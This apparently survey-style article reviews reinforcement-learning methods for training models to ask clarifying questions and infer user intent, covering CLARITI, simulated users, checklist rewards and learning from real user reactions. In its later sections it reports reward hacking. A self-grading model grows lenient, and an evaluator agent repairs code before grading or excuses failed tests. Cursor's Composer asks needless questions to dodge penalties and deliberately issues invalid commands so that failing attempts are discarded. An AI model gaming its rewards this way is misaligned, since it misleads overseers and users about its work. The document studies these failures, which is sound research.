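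CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores between 0 and 1. They measure whether the model asks for new information, whether its questions are specific to the issue, whether the user can answer them, and whether they concern the most useful categories. The checks run in that order, and a set of questions that fails an early check earns nothing for the later ones. Otherwise, a model could read that a build failed with exit code 1 and still earn reward by asking for the exit code, which any user can answer.

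The researchers tested the result on 250 shortened issues.

| Source of the questions | Issues solved (%) | Questions per issue | Answerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4 | 0 | – |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2 | 1.5 | 38.2 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4 | 2.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 | 33.9 |
| CLARITI without the usefulness score | 32.0 | 2.2 | 39.0 |
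| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 | 36.9 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 | 37.3 |
| Original issue supplied instead | 41.6 | – | – |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its 1.2-point lead is a difference of only three issues, so the main result is that it asked fewer questions. It asked about errors in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.

Removing the answerability score eliminated almost all of the benefit. Vijayvargiya and colleagues take this as evidence that unanswerable questions hurt the agent by filling its context with useless text. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano had about the same share of answerable questions and still solved 29.6% of the issues.

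The person who wrote the original issue supplied the true intent, and a language model hid part of it. This works at scale, but it limits the reward to needs that somebody wrote down. If the shop owner's request were one of the training issues, a question about orders that are already paid would count as unanswerable because the issue never mentions them, and CLARITI would get a lower reward for asking it. The researchers also found that CLARITI was worse than GPT-5 at noticing gaps that only a deep understanding of the code would reveal, such as the duplicate charges.

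### Rewarding the question or the result

HiL-Bench and CLARITI both reward questions directly. Rewarding only the finished task could be enough in principle, since an agent that asks the right question succeeds more often. In practice, this probably depends on how often an untrained agent asks the right question by chance.

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, tested this with a simulated household robot. A user asks for "the cup" in a home with several cups, and the robot can look around and ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the cup is red. The simulator records which cup the user wants. A language model uses this record to work out the steps of the task and all the shortest series of questions that would identify the cup. These steps and questions determine the rewards.

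When the researchers rewarded only progress on the task, the robot did little better than chance. It has to explore, ask up to four suitable questions and then fetch the right object. It will rarely do all of this by luck, so a reward for the result alone gives it little to learn from. When the researchers also rewarded it for asking the right questions, its success rate was 40.3% higher than the best alternative's in unfamiliar homes, and 19.1% higher on unfamiliar kinds of ambiguity.

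*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for using the required format and for asking questions that a judging model rated relevant, clear and specific, but not for completing the task. On MultiWOZ, a benchmark of conversations about bookings, the trained model's success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1%. The training conversations were synthetic, with ambiguities inserted deliberately. A judge can recognize a sensible question about such an ambiguity from the conversation alone, but it would have more trouble with the shop owner's request, which seems complete.

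### Covering every reading

A model can also answer each plausible reading of an ambiguous request. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to do this. In one example, a conversation about the singer Hilary Duff mentions her husband and her son, and the user then asks, "What is his name?" The model should reply that her husband is Mike Comrie and her son is Luca.

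The training data include every valid answer to each question. If a question has several, the reward is recall, the share of the valid answers that the model gave. If it has only one, the reward is precision, the share of the model's answers that are valid.

For the question about Duff's family, naming only the husband earns 0.5, and naming both the husband and the son earns 1. If the user had asked for the son's name, giving both names would earn only 0.5. The model therefore has to work out whether a question is ambiguous before deciding how many answers to give.

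A program can check answers to database questions by running the queries and comparing the results. A request for "the required experience for the best-paid role" could mean the minimum or the preferred number of years. After reinforcement learning, the model covered every valid reading of 74.1% of the ambiguous questions in Ambrosia, the benchmark it had trained on, compared with 3.8% when it was only prompted. A version trained to imitate correct answers reached 66.4%, but it had mostly learned the patterns of that benchmark. On an unfamiliar benchmark, AmbiQT, it covered all readings of 21.9% of the questions, compared with 49.1% for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

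The results were weaker for questions about a text, where the reward measured only how many words an answer shared with the reference. The model covered all readings of 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, up from 45.5% with prompting. But on clear questions, only about 41% of its answers were valid, the same as before training, so it was still offering unnecessary alternatives. The recall reward doesn't penalize extra answers, and three quarters of the training examples were ambiguous by design.

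In this method, the datasets' annotators supply the possible intents and the user picks the right one, which helps users who know what they meant. The shop owner meant exactly one thing by "retry", so a list of readings would help only if the model included "check whether the order is already paid".

### Practice with simulated users

Simulated users let a model practice whole conversations. Each user has a hidden specification that serves as the true intent, and the reward depends on how well the result matches it.

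*SWEET-RL* (2025) includes a benchmark, ColBench, in which an agent works with a simulated partner to create something the partner already has a finished version of in mind. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 6.9% of the time when it had to deliver immediately and 22.4% when it could talk to the partner first. With conversation, GPT-4o reached 40.4%, while o1-mini reached only 30.3% despite being better at mathematics and coding. In this case, strength on checkable problems did not bring strength at finding out what a partner wanted, but this is weak evidence about RLVR because both models are old and they differ in other ways.

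*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight training environments. In one, the agent must uncover the details missing from a request. In another, it must learn a traveler's preferences and recommend a booking. A language model simulates the user, but fixed rules determine the reward, so a friendly reply earns nothing unless the agent has made progress.

Progress can come at any point in a conversation, so the researchers compared ways of adding up the rewards. One of them favors early progress:

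R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward in the first turn and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.8, a preference that the agent learns in the first turn is worth 1, and the same preference learned in the fourth turn is worth 0.51. How the researchers totaled a conversation's rewards mattered more than how they divided the credit among its turns. The models also had to imitate good conversations before reinforcement learning, or they soon stopped improving.

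Qian and colleagues report that their models could do even better with real people than with simulated users, which they attribute to people's helpful hints. In customer service, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulated users were more cooperative than real ones, so simulated users can be either less or more helpful than real people.

*MIMESIS* (2026) tested agents trained with UserRL on users played by several newer models. On the travel task, the score stayed between 12.2 and 13.8. On a task where the agent has to change the user's mind, it ranged from 8.7 with Kimi K3 as the user to 45.2 with GPT-5.6. The choice of simulator evidently matters much more when success depends on how the user reacts than when the user only has to reveal preferences from a list.

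More realistic user simulators also make the reward harder to define. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that assistants struggled more when the user was played by a model trained to imitate users, which sometimes added demands not in its instructions. Real users do this too, but a reward based on the original specification doesn't measure whether the assistant met the new demands.

### Users who don't yet know what they want

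Most simulated users know their requirements, so the model only needs to ask. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a user who starts with a vague wish, such as a poem with an animal in it, and becomes aware of more specific wishes only when the model brings them up.

The researchers start from a finished work, such as a short story. A language model lists the requirements the story satisfies and makes each one more general step by step, which produces a tree. For example, "includes a cat" might become "includes a pet", then "includes an animal". The simulated user can talk only about requirements it has already discovered. If it knows that it wants a pet but not which kind, it answers "What type of pet?" vaguely. It discovers that it wants a cat if the model being trained asks specifically about a cat or writes a draft with one in it. Near misses count a little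 toward this discovery, so seeing several wrong animals can also help.

The model earns 1 point for each newly discovered wish and loses up to 1 point for an overlong response. For example, a draft that reveals two wishes but has a length penalty of 0.3 earns 1.7 points.

This changes which behavior earns reward. When the researchers told an untrained Llama model to help users discover what they wanted, its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6 to 40.0 because it asked questions that the user could not answer. With the same instruction, Qwen3-8B offered concrete options instead, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0. Training raised it to 45.2. Most of that gain came from imitating the best simulated conversations and learning from pairs of better and worse responses. The final stage of reinforcement learning added only 1.2 points.

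Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between the trained and ordinary models is one person. More convincingly, users of the trained model were satisfied earlier in the conversation, and some said it had anticipated what they wanted. Others found its options overwhelming.

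The researchers take the true intent from the finished story, a clever way to avoid manual work. But a story satisfies many requirements that its author never cared about, and the tree includes them all as wishes. The researchers also assume that users never abandon a wish, which seems reasonable for short writing tasks, since users really changed their minds in only four of the 75 conversations.

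Like this simulated user, the shop owner would recognize a requirement ("charge each order once") as soon as an agent mentioned it. However, the simulated user has vague wishes and no false beliefs, and the agent has no records to search. The training rewards good suggestions, but an agent in the shop would first have to learn from the logs which suggestion to make.

### From a request to a checklist

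Rubrics need no simulated user. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R7B on about 56,000 instructions that DeepSeek-R1 had turned into checklists of yes-or-no questions. In their example, a user asks for two mystery books in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, and a fixed closing phrase. One checklist question is whether the response names each book's author. A second model checks every item, and the reward is the share of items satisfied. A response that omits only the authors earns 0.8.

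On IFEval, the benchmark of explicit constraints, the model's score rose from 73.9 to 85.0 with the larger of two judging models. Training with exact rules instead of a judge raised it to 88.9. The checklist helped most when the judge was weak. With the smaller judge, the model scored 84.2 when the judge used a checklist, compared with 80.8 when it graded the whole response at once. With the larger judge, the two methods did about equally well.

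The researchers also compared checklists from different sources, keeping the smaller judge. Partway through training, the model scored 75.1 with checklists it had written itself before training, 82.4 with checklists from DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9 with the dataset's own list of constraints. So even a capable model lost something when it turned an instruction into a checklist, although the instruction stated all its requirements. IFEval doesn't test unstated requirements, so the experiment can't show whether a checklist would include them.

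In the shop, a model that had only the owner's request might check whether the module detects a timeout and whether it tries again. The plain retry module passes both checks. If someone adds a third check, that each order is charged once, the module fails it. Partial credit still gives the module a reward of 2/3, although its value to the owner is 0 under the rule that every requirement must hold.

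A model that grades its own answers can raise its reward more easily by becoming lenient than by improving its answers. In the simplest version of one experiment, the model's IFEval score fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps. The score improved slightly, to 77.0, when the researchers also trained the model to grade examples with known labels, took several votes on each item and penalized generous grades.

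### Judges that try the product

Some requirements become visible only when someone uses the result. For web pages, *The Verification Horizon* describes checklists that average 26 items and cover functions, content, appearance, layout and ease of use. A judge that saw only the code and screenshots ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did. But it agreed with people in only 34–41% of individual comparisons between two pages, and reinforcement learning depends on such comparisons between attempts at the same task. The model being trained also learned to write increasingly long code, which raised its score with this kind of judge.

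The Qwen Team therefore built a judge that operates the page. A planning model reads the request and the page's structure and writes a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A browser carries them out and records what happens, and a judging model scores the recording against the checklist. Training with this judge improved results on test tasks, and code length stayed stable. In a separate experiment, the team used the judge to choose the best of four attempts as training examples, and the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

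An interactive judge of this kind could check for some needs that no user would state, such as a menu closing again after it opens. But the planner writes all the actions in advance, so the judge can't investigate anything odd that comes up during the test. It also tests the page in a browser, with no real customers or bank involved. If a checkout page retried a payment, the recording would look perfect because the second charge would appear only on a bank statement.

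For whole programs, the team tried an agent that reads the specification, writes its own checklist and tests the code. At first it often judged code without running it, and in other cases it repaired the code before grading it or made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of several programs on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%, but even more detailed instructions lowered this to 59.6%. The team defined "best" by each project's original test suite. An evaluator chosen this way is good at predicting the results of those tests, but may get no credit for noticing a need that they omit.

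### Learning from real users' reactions

Real users have their own intent, so researchers don't have to invent it. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 work sessions between senior software engineers at the company and a coding assistant. Another model labeled 535,737 rounds, each a user message and the assistant's response, by whether the user reacted positively, negatively or neutrally.

Excluding initial requests, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users usually just move on to the next request. The labeling model attributed 56.6% of the negative reactions to errors in doing the task and 21.1% to misunderstanding. Users therefore objected to a misunderstanding in about 4% of their follow-up messages. The share of complaints due to misunderstanding is close to what Tang and colleagues found among other developers.

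The team trained the assistant directly on the recorded sessions because they expected it to learn to exploit a reward model trained on these reactions. Relative to a frozen copy of the model, the method makes a response more likely if the user reacted well and less likely if the user reacted badly. The model learns to imitate responses that got a neutral reaction.

Compared with imitating all the sessions equally, this raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on one of the company's own benchmarks from 14.8% to 28.1%. Leaving out the responses that users disliked made the model worse, so even those responses were useful for training.

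These gains don't show that the model got better at understanding requests, because SWE-bench Verified has no user for it to misunderstand. When the team graded the model's behavior on tasks it failed, they highlighted improvements in efficiency (34.5%), communication (26.5%) and execution (13.9%). That is plausible, since execution errors made up most of the complaints.

If the assistant follows an instruction correctly and the user objects anyway, the labeling model records the objection as both negative and unreasonable. Some of these users are being unfair, but others gave an instruction that didn't express what they wanted, and their objections are the best evidence of the difference. A developer who discarded all "unreasonable" complaints would lose that evidence.

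### A model that asked too much

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on live use. It turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. This avoids simulating users, which they consider much harder than simulating the computer an agent works on. In a comparison run on real users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the project, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

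But Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid penalties. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and a question involved no edit to penalize. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it. If the user has a 40% chance of keeping the edit, editing earns −0.2 on average and asking earns 0, so the model gets more reward by asking even if it has nothing to find out. The company noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

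The opposite happens when nobody answers the model's questions during training, because a question can then only lower the reward. In both cases, how often the model asks questions depends on the scoring and is weak evidence of how well it understands the user. An earlier version of Composer had exploited its training in a similar way. The company discarded attempts that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when the attempt was likely to fail.

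Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they are trying to get something done. That holds for faults that users notice before the model gets its feedback. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so it would be rewarded for the plain retry module long before the shop's customers complained.
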